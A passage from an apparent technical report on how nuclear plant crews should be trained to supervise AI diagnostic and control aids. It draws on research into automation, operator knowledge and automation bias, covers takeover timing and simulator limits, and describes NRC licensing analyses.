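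The instruction helped trainees with faults they hadn't seen in practice. Theory alone helped somewhat, and theory with rules helped most. The rules group had also learned the theory, so this result doesn't show that rules work better than understanding. The rule about the vessel is also plant knowledge, in a form that someone can use quickly.

Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, separated the effect of knowing how a system works from the effect of having procedures for running it. Participants ran PLANT, a simulation in which fluid flows through tanks joined by valves, and tried to keep up production while diagnosing failures. Everyone got minimal instructions. One group also got procedures, another got the principles governing the plant's behavior, and another got both.

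A written test confirmed that the groups had learned different things. But the instruction made no difference to production or to how well people diagnosed unfamiliar failures, the task where supporters of teaching theory expect it to help. The groups with procedures did control the plant more steadily. These results fit a wider pattern in which at least five process-control experiments between 1962 and 1985 found that teaching theory or principles did not improve performance, and in some cases performance got worse.

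Two later experiments found more benefit from teaching theory. In one, trainees who had learned a technical account of the plant were better at diagnosing new faults that resembled the practiced ones than trainees who had learned diagnostic rules. Neither group could solve new faults of a different kind. In the other, four groups learned to find faults in a simulated mixing plant, and all became accurate. One group had learned the plant's structure, its chains of cause and effect, and how its controls and instruments could hide a fault. When the researchers switched the plant to automatic control, this group did better than those taught rules of thumb or a fixed search method. It was also the most accurate on a plant none of the groups had seen.

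Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what was taught as "theory". Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, warns that training departments easily overdo theory, since they can fill a course with a diluted version of the physics and chemistry behind a plant's design. Trainees then have to turn it into skill by themselves. Shepherd recommends teaching knowledge alongside the practice that uses it. Teaching operators how their own plant's controls can mask its faults is much closer to the job than lecturing them on thermodynamics.

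In several studies of process control and electronics repair, scores on theory tests did not predict how well people did the work. Williams and Whitmore (1959) found that electronics technicians knew the most theory and were worst at troubleshooting just after their training. Three years later, they knew the least theory and were best at troubleshooting. An operator could therefore pass a written test on how an AI component works without being any better at catching its mistakes.

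### Two ways to search for a fault

Goodstein distinguishes two ways of diagnosing a fault. A person can match the symptoms to a remembered pattern, as a doctor does when recognizing chickenpox. This is fast and needs few readings, but only works if the person knows the right pattern. Alternatively, a person can compare the plant with how it should look when healthy and narrow down where the two differ. This takes more readings and time, and requires a good picture of normal operation. But it doesn't require experience of the fault, so new or multiple faults disrupt it less.

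Shepherd concludes that instructors should check how trainees reach a diagnosis as well as whether it is right. Only trainees who analyze the problem, rather than just recognizing patterns, can apply the skill to faults they haven't seen before.

A diagnostic network works largely by matching patterns. If its operators do the same, they are likely to struggle with the same faults, because both may have been trained on similar simulator scenarios. Crews would complement the network better if they could start from how the plant normally operates and narrow down the fault themselves. With the failed flow meter, for example, they would see that only one reading was out of place.

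A Nordic project tried to teach this skill to working crews. The researchers interviewed reactor crews and airline pilots about confusing incidents they had handled, and turned the answers into a short list of general rules. One rule was to find the points before and after the trouble where conditions are still normal, then search systematically between them. The utility and the training center asked the researchers to leave out more specific rules, in case crews confused them with operating instructions. Utilities that write special rules for supervising an AI could face the same risk of confusion.

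Six crews from the Ringhals plant in Sweden took a five-hour course in the rules, and five other crews did not. The researchers then observed all 11 in a simulator. They planned to measure how long each crew took to recognize the symptoms, and to assess whether it identified the cause, understood the consequences and acted to counter the disturbance. Goodstein reports that operators who took the course were very satisfied with having a structured method for disturbances that few or no instructions covered. But satisfaction is weak evidence of better diagnosis, and a comparison of 11 crews could reliably detect only a large effect.

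### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island is the best-known case of a crew misunderstanding its plant. On March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators at Unit 2 stopped. The reactor tripped as designed, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

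The operators misread two indications. One of them was a panel light that went out, which they took to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped. To read it correctly, they needed to know how the indicator worked, which is a very modest kind of knowledge of mechanism.

The other indication was the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the cooling system's pressure. Operators used this level to judge how much water the whole system held. As the pressure fell, coolant boiled elsewhere in the system and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core eventually melted.

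The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found the operators' training greatly deficient. It might have been adequate for normal operation, but it paid too little attention to serious accidents. The simulator the operators had trained on could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. The crew was in much the same position as a diagnostic network trained on data with no tube ruptures.

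The commission did not blame the operators alone. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. Operators at Davis-Besse cut back the emergency cooling, as the Three Mile Island crew later did. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that crews needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. More theory might have helped the crew there, but a one-page description of what had happened in Ohio would have helped too.

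### More knowledge, or less need for it

The NRC and the industry responded to the Three Mile Island accident in part by adding a shift technical advisor, to bring more knowledge to each shift. The advisor needed an engineering degree or its equivalent and training in how the plant responds to accidents. During the accident, an advisor might have asked how the pressurizer could be filling while the pressure was so low.

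They also made crews less dependent on getting the diagnosis right. Older emergency procedures were organized by event, so a crew had to identify the event, such as a broken steam pipe or a ruptured tube, before choosing a procedure. A wrong diagnosis led to the wrong procedure. Goodstein adds that, as Three Mile Island showed, instructions for major accidents do not necessarily cover less severe ones.

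Newer procedures are based largely on symptoms. Crews check a short list of safety functions, such as whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the core has enough cooling, and act to restore any that are failing, whatever the cause. One check compares the coolant's temperature with its boiling point, which falls with pressure. Water boils at about 342 °C at 15 megapascals, close to a pressurized water reactor's normal pressure, but at about 286 °C at 7 megapascals, roughly the pressure an hour into the accident at Three Mile Island. If the coolant is at or near its boiling point, the procedure requires the crew to keep the emergency cooling running, even if the pressurizer looks full. The crew can do this without knowing that a valve is stuck.

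Symptom-based procedures still require knowledge. Someone has to notice when an instrument is wrong. Crews also usually need a diagnosis to repair the plant, but they can make it after the core is safe.

AI diagnostic aids could undo some of this progress. If an aid recommends a procedure based on the fault it has identified, the crew's response again depends on a diagnosis. The risk is much smaller if the crew keeps checking the safety functions independently, since a wrong diagnosis should then show up as a function that isn't recovering.

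### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, do not straightforwardly prove that operators must know how their automation works, though they are sometimes cited as proof. Boeing's decision not to tell pilots about the MCAS software was still indefensible.

The day before the first crash, in October 2018, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They had not heard of MCAS either, but when they saw the aircraft repeatedly trimming its nose down, they switched off the electric trim motor and landed safely. Knowing the aircraft and an existing procedure let them solve the problem without knowing its cause.

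After that crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines about the symptoms and the response. In March 2019 the pilots of the second aircraft also switched off the trim motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They knew more about the problem than the first crews had, but that knowledge was not enough. Pilots should know that an automatic function exists, what it can move and how to stop it. Designers also have to make sure that pilots can still fly the aircraft after stopping it.

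### Teaching people about an AI's errors

Research on conventional automation already contains both main approaches to teaching people about AI. *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) reviews ideas for making automation predictable. One is to give the people who work with it access to the causes and rules behind its behavior. Another is to tell them its purpose, capability and reliability. The review does not test which works better.

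Experiments with AI have mostly studied knowledge of limits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had online workers inspect objects on an imaginary assembly line with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also reject the advice and earn nothing. Someone who always accepted it would break even on average:

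0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents

Someone who knew exactly when the AI erred would earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Nobody told the workers when it erred, so they had to learn this from feedback.

Participants learned to recognize the AI's errors best when the errors followed a simple, consistent pattern, such as one type of object that the AI always got wrong. They did worse when the pattern was complicated or partly random, even though the AI was just as accurate. A utility choosing between two models might therefore prefer the one whose mistakes are easier to describe, even if it makes slightly more of them.

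In a related experiment, the same group replaced the AI with a more accurate version after people had got used to the old one. When the new version made mistakes in cases the old one had handled reliably, the person and the AI together could do worse than before. This supports the earlier concern about retraining.

In the assembly line game, people got feedback after every object. Operators in a plant may wait months to see a diagnostic aid make a serious mistake, so someone would have to teach them the pattern of its mistakes. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this kind of teaching in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Their 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds, with an AI's help. Some saw short descriptions of how well the AI did on particular kinds of case. The descriptions could make people more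 accurate by helping them spot the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was strong. This is the most direct evidence for teaching operators an AI's limits, but it covers only weak points the researchers already knew about.

General lessons about machine learning have been less effective. Chiang and Yin (2022) gave members of the public different tutorials before asking them to make decisions with a model's help. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task, but none of the tutorials changed how much weaker performers relied on the model. Licensed operators are presumably good at their task, so a tutorial about the specific model might help them too. The result also fits Kieras's finding that people benefit from specifics about the device they are using.

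A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues had a less encouraging result. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice for three cases. Those physicians scored about 14 percentage points lower than those who received correct advice.

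Every doctor in the trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. But these doctors had relevant expertise and had taken a substantial course, and they still followed bad advice. A few hours on automation bias in annual training probably won't stop operators from doing the same.

The experiment on apartment prices described earlier is the most direct test of whether understanding a model's mechanism helps people catch its failures. People who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes. But none of them had studied it beforehand, and an operator who had spent a week studying a small decision tree might do better.

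### What carries over to licensed crews

Researchers seldom test these questions on real crews. Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, say this is because full simulators are expensive, complex plants take a long time to learn, and few qualified operators are available. Having so few operators also makes it hard to control for what each one already knows. Simpler simulations may still pose the same kind of problem as a real plant, but Jelsma and Bijlstra caution that the results may be less valid. They cite the suggestion that such experiments are best used to choose what to test in more realistic ones.

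Some of the findings seem likely to hold for nuclear plant crews. Knowing how a system works helps when people can use that knowledge to work out what to do. This was true in studies of a toy control panel and a simulated chemical plant, and Three Mile Island is consistent with it. Crews will probably also handle AI errors they have practiced better than new ones, and learn errors more easily when they follow a simple pattern.

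The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to operators. Participants in these experiments started with almost no knowledge of the system, so a 20-minute lesson could make a big difference. Operators already have years of plant knowledge, so a lesson on an AI component might add little. They also work in crews, so a second person may catch what the first misses.

None of these studies compares the value of knowing how an AI component works with the value of knowing when it errs among licensed crews supervising one. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning crews to learn how a diagnostic aid works, when it errs, both, or neither, and having them use the aid in a full-scope simulator. All four groups should train for the same number of hours, with ordinary plant practice making up any difference. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the extra training time, which was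 a problem in Kieras and Bovair's experiment.

Each crew would then face a normal shift, a fault that the aid diagnoses correctly, an error by the aid that the training covered, and one that it didn't. Researchers would count how often crews accepted wrong diagnoses and rejected correct ones, and time their recovery. If knowing the mechanism is as valuable as its supporters believe, the crews who were taught it should do better on the untaught error. The experiment should also use two aids, one small enough for crews to learn how it works and one too large, because the results may differ.

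The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. A crew can be surprised only once, since after one bad diagnosis it will be suspicious of the next. If half of the crews without a particular course would accept the untaught wrong diagnosis, and a quarter of the crews with it would, researchers would need about 58 crews in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same 116 crews could test both courses, but testing a second aid would double the number. The US fleet has roughly 500 crews, so the experiment is possible only if many utilities take part.

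## Can operators keep the knowledge and use it in time?

Experiments on training usually test people within hours or days of the lesson. An operator may need the lesson two years later, after the AI component has been right every time. By then the operator may have forgotten the lesson or stopped checking the AI, or the utility may have replaced the version of the model that the lesson described. Even an operator who remembers everything may not have enough time to use it.

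### Skills that automation leaves unused

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators in industrial plants lose skills when their work is automated. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Operators keep the skills for taking over only through practice, which the automation has removed. They also have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need to be better than usual at a task they may not have done for months.

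Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching a process can become an inexperienced one. Experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct themselves repeatedly. At the steam generator, an operator who had lost this skill might open the feedwater valve too far and then close it too far, and would then have trouble telling whether the swings in water level came from a fault or from their own manual control.

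Knowledge also fades, and people remember best what they use often. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge expected trainees who learned theory in a classroom without practical exercises to understand and remember little of it. Operators could easily understand and remember just as little of a lecture on an AI component's error rates.

Later evidence from aviation supports Bainbridge's concern. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a study for the NRC, discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. The airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised pilots could not control the aircraft by hand. Investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings. In 2013, the US aviation regulator warned airlines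 that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when workload was low.

Reactor crews practice emergency response in a simulator throughout their careers, which should preserve that skill. Crews may be more likely to lose skill at routine adjustments that an automatic controller has taken over and that simulator training rarely covers. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or training them on a simulator if that was impractical. The automated plants that need the least intervention may therefore need to spend the most on operator training.

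### Does more automation make failures worse?

A utility can automate a task to different degrees. A diagnostic aid might only flag an odd reading, or it might also name the fault, recommend a procedure, and carry it out unless the operator objects. Some researchers think each step makes a later failure harder to handle. They call this the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

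Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize the main evidence, their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the automation was reliable. But they were less aware of what the system was doing, and performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely to occur when the automation selected actions as well as analyzing information. This suggests that an aid that names a fault is less risky than one that also chooses the procedure.

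O'Hara and Higgins describe a typical experiment, in which students managed a simulated environmental control system with help from a fault-management aid. The simplest version of the aid guided their search for a fault. The next diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, and the most advanced also carried out those actions unless the student stopped it within 45 seconds. The aid failed in 10 percent of trials, and students coped better with the failure if they had been using the simplest version.

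Licensed nuclear crews did not show the same pattern. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with varying amounts of help from procedure software. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

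*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes other simulator studies that also failed to show the effect. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent power while operators dealt with failures. The researchers found 17 moments when operators had probably lost track of events, but after examining them concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without making failures harder to handle. That result is weaker evidence about crews, because the participants worked alone and one slide describes most of them as engineers, although another calls them licensed operators.

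Jamieson and Skraaning think the laboratory results may not apply to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis included anyone other than students and those four show no consistent pattern.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the 2020 experiment did not properly test the effect, because a valve in the plant failed while the procedure software kept working. Software that helps crews manage faults, and doesn't fail itself, might well improve their performance. They also object that:

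- the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were;
- there were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference;
- the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning defend the awareness measure, noting that it had detected differences between scenarios and that similar experiments in the same laboratory had found the expected effects. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) continues the argument over what counts as a failure. It warns that a definition can be too narrow as well as too broad, and reviews three aviation events that don't fit the narrow definition.

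For AI components, it matters a great deal whether the plant or the automation has failed. The 2020 experiment is reassuring about a working AI during a plant fault, but it is much less informative about a crew that receives a wrong diagnosis while the plant is healthy. The evidence on failed automation is more relevant there, but it comes mostly from students. It would be unwise to assume that licensed crews would do as badly as the students did, or that failed automation wouldn't affect them.

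### Giving some of the work back

One proposed remedy is adaptive automation, which adjusts the machine's share of a task as the work proceeds. An operator's command, a drop in performance or a physiological sign of high workload might trigger the change. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and people's understanding of the automation.

Researchers found only one study that specifically tested whether periodically doing an automated task by hand helps people deal with automation failures. In this 1996 experiment, nonprofessionals in a flight simulator did tracking and fuel management tasks while an automatic system monitored the engines. Some of them periodically took over the engine monitoring. After a period of doing the task by hand, their monitoring performance was about 66 percent better when the automation failed.

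A utility could try something similar by having an operator control the feedwater valve for 20 minutes of each shift while the plant is steady. This would maintain the operator's skill with the valve and knowledge of how the plant responds. It would not teach the operator how the AI fails, because the AI would not be in use.

Adaptive automation can also interrupt an operator's work when it changes who has control, or leave the operator unsure who is controlling what. If a workload measurement hovers around its threshold, control could switch repeatedly between the person and the machine. Operators generally prefer to trigger the changes themselves, although this gives them one more thing to do when they are busy. For a reactor, scheduled practice that the crew can postpone seems safer than software that hands over control of a valve without being asked.

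### Paying attention to something that rarely fails

Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens, even highly motivated people no longer notice changes reliably. Having operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Reactor operators have other work and don't stare at one screen for a whole shift, so their attention may last longer, but a utility still shouldn't count on them to notice a rare AI error just by watching. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

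Operators may also check less because they have learned from experience that checking is unnecessary. Researchers call this complacency. It is closely related to automation bias, which *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) divides into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a crew might overlook a failing pump because the diagnostic aid gives no alert, or treat a feedwater valve as stuck because the aid reports that it is, even though the steady water level indicates otherwise.

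Stein writes mainly about people who review safety documents, but draws on experiments in other fields. In a randomized study of clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations accompanied the biased advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the improvement was not statistically significant. In another study, manipulated advice reduced trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces from 57 to 48 percent.

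Pilots have made similar mistakes. Some said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, then shut one down in a simulator when they got such an alert. They presumably knew the right response but did not use that knowledge in the moment.

Knowing about automation bias seems to do little by itself to reduce it. A systematic review cited by Stein found the bias even in people who had been warned that the system was imperfect and had access to contradictory evidence. Pilots benefit more from training in which the automation fails than from warnings that it might, though such training does not eliminate the bias. Expertise also reduces it, but experts still make both kinds of error.

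Having several people in the control room may help less than it seems. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. People made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable for the result, but just following a procedure did not prevent errors as well. A supervisor could make one operator responsible for checking the AI's diagnosis against instruments the AI doesn't use. When there is time, that operator could also state a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

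### When the model changes

Operators may remember their training and still be wrong about the AI if the utility has retrained or replaced the model. The earlier assembly-line experiments suggested that even a more accurate version can cause trouble if it fails in situations where the old one was reliable. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest designing training programs that can change along with the AI.

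Frequent updates to an AI component are hard to fit into the existing requalification schedule. Licensed US operators requalify in cycles of up to 24 months, with an operating test every year. If a utility retrained a diagnostic aid every three months, operators would use eight versions in a 24-month cycle but take two operating tests, so at least six versions would never appear in a test.

Crews also attend refresher training between tests, typically every five or six weeks, but they take turns. With a six-week rotation, the last crew would learn about a new version around five weeks after the first. If the utility installed the new version as soon as the first crew had trained, the last crew would be using it without training for more than a third of its 13-week life.

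The utility could avoid this by installing a new version only after every crew has trained, and by combining several updates into one release. Waiting is a problem if the current version has already lost accuracy through drift. In that case, the utility might tell crews to disregard certain diagnoses, or switch the aid off until the new version is ready.

Some updates would need more training than others. Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same set of events and list every case in which their outputs differ. A short briefing might be enough if the new version only corrects old mistakes, but crews should see examples of any new mistakes it makes. The test set can miss differences, so a short list doesn't prove that the two versions behave alike.

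### Can a simulator reproduce the AI's errors?

*Novices as models of expert operators* recounts that after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC changed its rules to require utilities to have simulators for operating tests and requalification training. To practice with an AI component, crews need a simulator that includes the AI and its mistakes.

If the model is fixed, engineers can install an exact copy in the simulator, but simulated inputs tend to be cleaner than real ones. A worn flow meter might drift in a way that nobody has programmed into the simulator, so operators would never see the resulting errors in training.

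The problem is worse if developers trained the model on data from the same simulator. The model would then work in the conditions it learned from, and would probably make fewer mistakes than in the plant. Crews could finish their training with too much confidence in it.

Instructors have at least two ways to show crews more realistic errors. They can replay plant data from a time when the model was wrong, but a recording cannot respond to what the crew does. They can also override the model's output with a wrong diagnosis while the simulated plant responds normally. This lets the crew practice recovering, but the invented error may not resemble one the model would make.

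AI is already coming to nuclear simulators, though mostly for purposes other than training operators to supervise AI. In October 2026, Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported that Nuclearn would work with GSE Solutions, a simulator company. GSE plans to give instructors AI tools that write scenarios, summarize crews' performance, create quizzes and explain the plant's physics. Nuclearn will separately use simulator data to develop its own tools, including decision support for operators. If a utility tests one of these tools only on the simulator that supplied its data, the results may overstate how well it works. The announcement does not mention reproducing an AI component's errors.

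No simulator can show crews a failure that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended training operators in general strategies, using events that the instructor knows about but the trainees don't. An unexpected wrong diagnosis from the AI would be a good event to use. Bainbridge advised against creating extra computer failures in the working plant to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

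### Is there enough time to intervene?

An operator can prevent the consequences of an AI error only if:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time for handover + time for the plant to respond < time available

The time available runs from when the error starts to when the harm can no longer be avoided. Handover here includes deciding to take control, telling the crew, operating the switch and making the first correction. The plant's response time is the delay before that correction takes full effect.

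In the steam generator example, the water level again starts at 50 percent and the reactor trips at 80. Suppose an alarm sounds at 60 percent, handover takes 1 minute, and the level takes 2 minutes to stop rising after the operator corrects the valve. An operator who knows little about the AI takes 8 minutes to diagnose the error, and one who knows its limits well takes 3. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from real crews.

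| | Slow drift in level: valve 5 points too far open | Faster rise: valve 10 points too far open | Fast transient: valve fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in level per minute | 1 point | 2 points | 10 points |
| Time available before a trip | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time until the alarm | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total with an 8-minute diagnosis | 21 minutes | 16 minutes | 12 minutes |
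| Total with a 3-minute diagnosis | 16 minutes | 11 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Total with an instant diagnosis | 13 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |

In the slow case, either operator can prevent the trip. Knowledge of the AI gives the second operator more time to spare, which would help if other alarms also needed attention. In the middle case, only the operator with that knowledge can prevent the trip, finishing with 4 minutes to spare. The other operator needs 8 minutes, which is 1 minute too long.

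In the fast case, the operator cannot correct the error in time, however much they know. Even if they recognized it the moment the alarm sounded, noticing, handover and the plant's response would take 4 minutes, and only 3 are available. The designers would have to slow the error down, for instance with the limiter described earlier, or have an automatic system handle it. Here the protection system trips the reactor, so the fuel stays safe. If there were no such protection and the consequences were serious, the design could not rely on the operator as the backup.

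Bainbridge similarly concluded that a process needs a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also describe highly autonomous AI whose output people could check in principle, but not within a reasonable time. If its failure could have serious consequences, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to handle the failure.

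Operators can sometimes save time by acting before they have a diagnosis. For example, a procedure might require them to switch the valve to manual whenever the level passes 60 percent for no known reason. This would let the less knowledgeable operator in the middle case act in time. The procedure requires frequent practice and only works if taking manual control is safe whatever the cause.

Average times can also mislead. If most crews diagnose an error in 3 minutes but one in ten needs 8, one crew in ten would fail in the middle case. A utility should therefore measure the whole range of times in a simulator, using crews that don't expect the AI to fail. An operator who has been monitoring the AI may also start more slowly than one who has been controlling the valve. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for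 what the process was doing, but operators won't have that long after an AI error.

### Taking control and giving it back

Before taking control, operators need to know what the AI is currently controlling. When Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco in 2013, the pilots thought the automatic throttle was maintaining the aircraft's speed. The throttle was in a mode that did not maintain speed, so neither it nor the pilots were controlling the speed, and the aircraft struck a seawall. O'Hara and Higgins discuss the crash as a case of mode confusion, in which people act on a mistaken belief about what state the automation is in.

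Mode confusion can arise when the automation changes state without the operator noticing, or when the operator expects a change that never happens. A prominent display helps mostly with the first problem. Crews can address the second by checking the state after every attempted switch. For example, an operator who takes over the feedwater valve should confirm that the panel shows "manual" and that the valve responds to a small adjustment.

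Operators also need to know which equipment the switch releases from AI control. Suppose the AI controls the feedwater pumps as well as the valve. If the switch releases only the valve, the AI might slow the pumps while the operator tries to add water. If it releases both, the operator needs to be ready to control the pumps too. The AI may also have been compensating for a problem such as a small leak, so the operator should check its recent commands before assuming the usual valve position is right.

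O'Hara and Higgins note that an unplanned change to manual control brings a period of very high workload and may require the crew to reassign its roles. If one operator has to hold the water level by hand, someone else has to take over that operator's other tasks. Crews should rehearse reassigning roles as well as switching to manual control.

Before giving control back to the AI, operators also need to know whether the cause of its error has been fixed. A steady water level shows that the operator has the plant under control, but not that the AI is working again. If a bad flow meter caused the error, the AI will probably repeat it until technicians repair the meter or engineers remove its readings from the AI's inputs. If nobody has found the cause, the crew has little reason to trust the AI with the valve again.

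The plant also has to be back within the AI's training range before the AI resumes control. If a controller was trained between 50 and 100 percent power, operators shouldn't return the valve to it at 40 percent just because the level is steady.

Finally, the operator should compare the AI's command with the valve's actual position before returning the valve to automatic. If the operator is holding the valve at 50 percent and the AI's command is 58 percent, switching immediately could move the valve by 8 percentage points. The display therefore needs to show the AI's command during manual control. Once the two positions agree and the crew has made the switch, an operator should watch the level closely for a while, ready to take over again.

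## Setting the knowledge requirement for a particular AI component

Before it installs an AI component, a utility has to decide what its own crew must know about that component, but it does not have to settle the general argument about operator knowledge. US rules for new plants require a sequence of analyses that could produce an answer, starting with how people will run the plant and ending with an examination.

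### From the concept of operations to the examination

Suppose a company designing a plant under Part 53 wants a diagnostic aid for abnormal events. The aid is a neural network that identifies the likely fault and recommends a procedure.

The company first writes a concept of operations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, which is § 53.730 of the NRC's rules, lists seven subjects for it:

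1. the plant's goals;
2. the roles and responsibilities of personnel and automation;
3. staffing, qualifications and training;
4. normal operations;
5. off-normal conditions and emergencies;
6. maintenance and modifications;
7. tests, inspections and surveillances.

For the diagnostic aid, the company might write that the aid's diagnosis is advisory, an operator checks it against other instruments, and the supervisor chooses the procedure. The company should also describe how the crew works when engineers have switched the aid off for maintenance.

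The next step is function allocation, in which the company assigns each safety function to human action, automation, active or passive safety features, or inherent characteristics of the reactor. If a person has to start a cooling pump and relies on the aid to know when, the aid affects a safety function assigned to people. The analysis could easily omit the aid, though, because diagnosing a fault is not itself a safety function. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also advise designers to consider the monitoring work they create for people when they give a function to a machine. The aid creates such work, because someone now has to catch its wrong diagnoses.

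The task analysis breaks such jobs into steps and identifies what each step requires. NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), interim guidance for the staff who review examination programs, describes one way to decide which tasks matter enough to test. Experts rate each task's frequency, difficulty, importance and risk, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. The ratings below are invented.

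| Task | Frequency | Difficulty | Importance | Risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the diagnosis against an instrument the aid doesn't use | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Disregard the aid when the plant is outside its training range | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Open the list of alternative diagnoses | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Report a routine software fault | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

A simple average gives the task of disregarding the aid the same score as opening a list, only because crews rarely need to disregard the aid. That would be a poor reason to leave the task off the examination, since people forget how to do things they rarely do. The NRC does not require companies to average the ratings. If a company uses a cutoff, it should document why and list what it excluded.

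The company then turns the tasks into a list of knowledge, skills and abilities. The NRC expects the list to cover how equipment connects to other systems, how operators monitor and control it, and how it behaves in normal operation and transients, much as the K/A catalogs do. The formal criteria refer mainly to "safety-significant" equipment, so a company that classified its diagnostic aid as less important might leave it off the list. The guidance's examples are the better model for an advisory tool because they include equipment with no safety classification that operators control or monitor.

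The list determines what the training covers. For plants that depend on their operators, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires a systems approach that gives trainees the knowledge they need to maintain the safety functions of that design. The company also needs a way to update the list when the plant changes, including when a retrained model has a new pattern of errors.

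For the examination, the company writes a test plan that matches each item on the list with a suitable kind of test. According to the NRC, written tests are best for fundamental knowledge and its application, while skill at operating equipment needs to be tested in a simulator or the real workplace. A written question could therefore test whether operators know the aid's training range, but testing whether they notice a wrong diagnosis while other alarms are sounding requires a simulator.

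Showing that the examination works is much harder. The most accurate method would be to let everyone who took the examination work on shift, including those who did badly, and compare their scores with their performance. The NRC doesn't allow this, so companies have to rely mainly on experts' judgment that the examination matches the job, and few experts have yet seen crews supervise an AI component.

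### How existing plants would do it

An operating plant already has a concept of operations, a job analysis and a K/A catalog, so its utility would work out what the AI component changes. *Development of an Assessment Methodology*, by Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues (2021) at Idaho National Laboratory, describes a similar sequence for existing plants that adopt advanced automation. The utility defines the new way of working, allocates functions, analyzes tasks and their risks, and then designs the system together with its procedures, training and staffing. It tests the result before putting it into service.

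The NRC's interim guidance is not meant for today's large reactors, whose examinations follow the older standards and catalogs. The utilities that run these reactors would add the new tasks to their own job analyses and write learning objectives from them. This is less work than starting from nothing but easier to do badly, because a utility could describe the diagnostic aid as just another display and never ask what new monitoring it requires.

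### Consequence and autonomy

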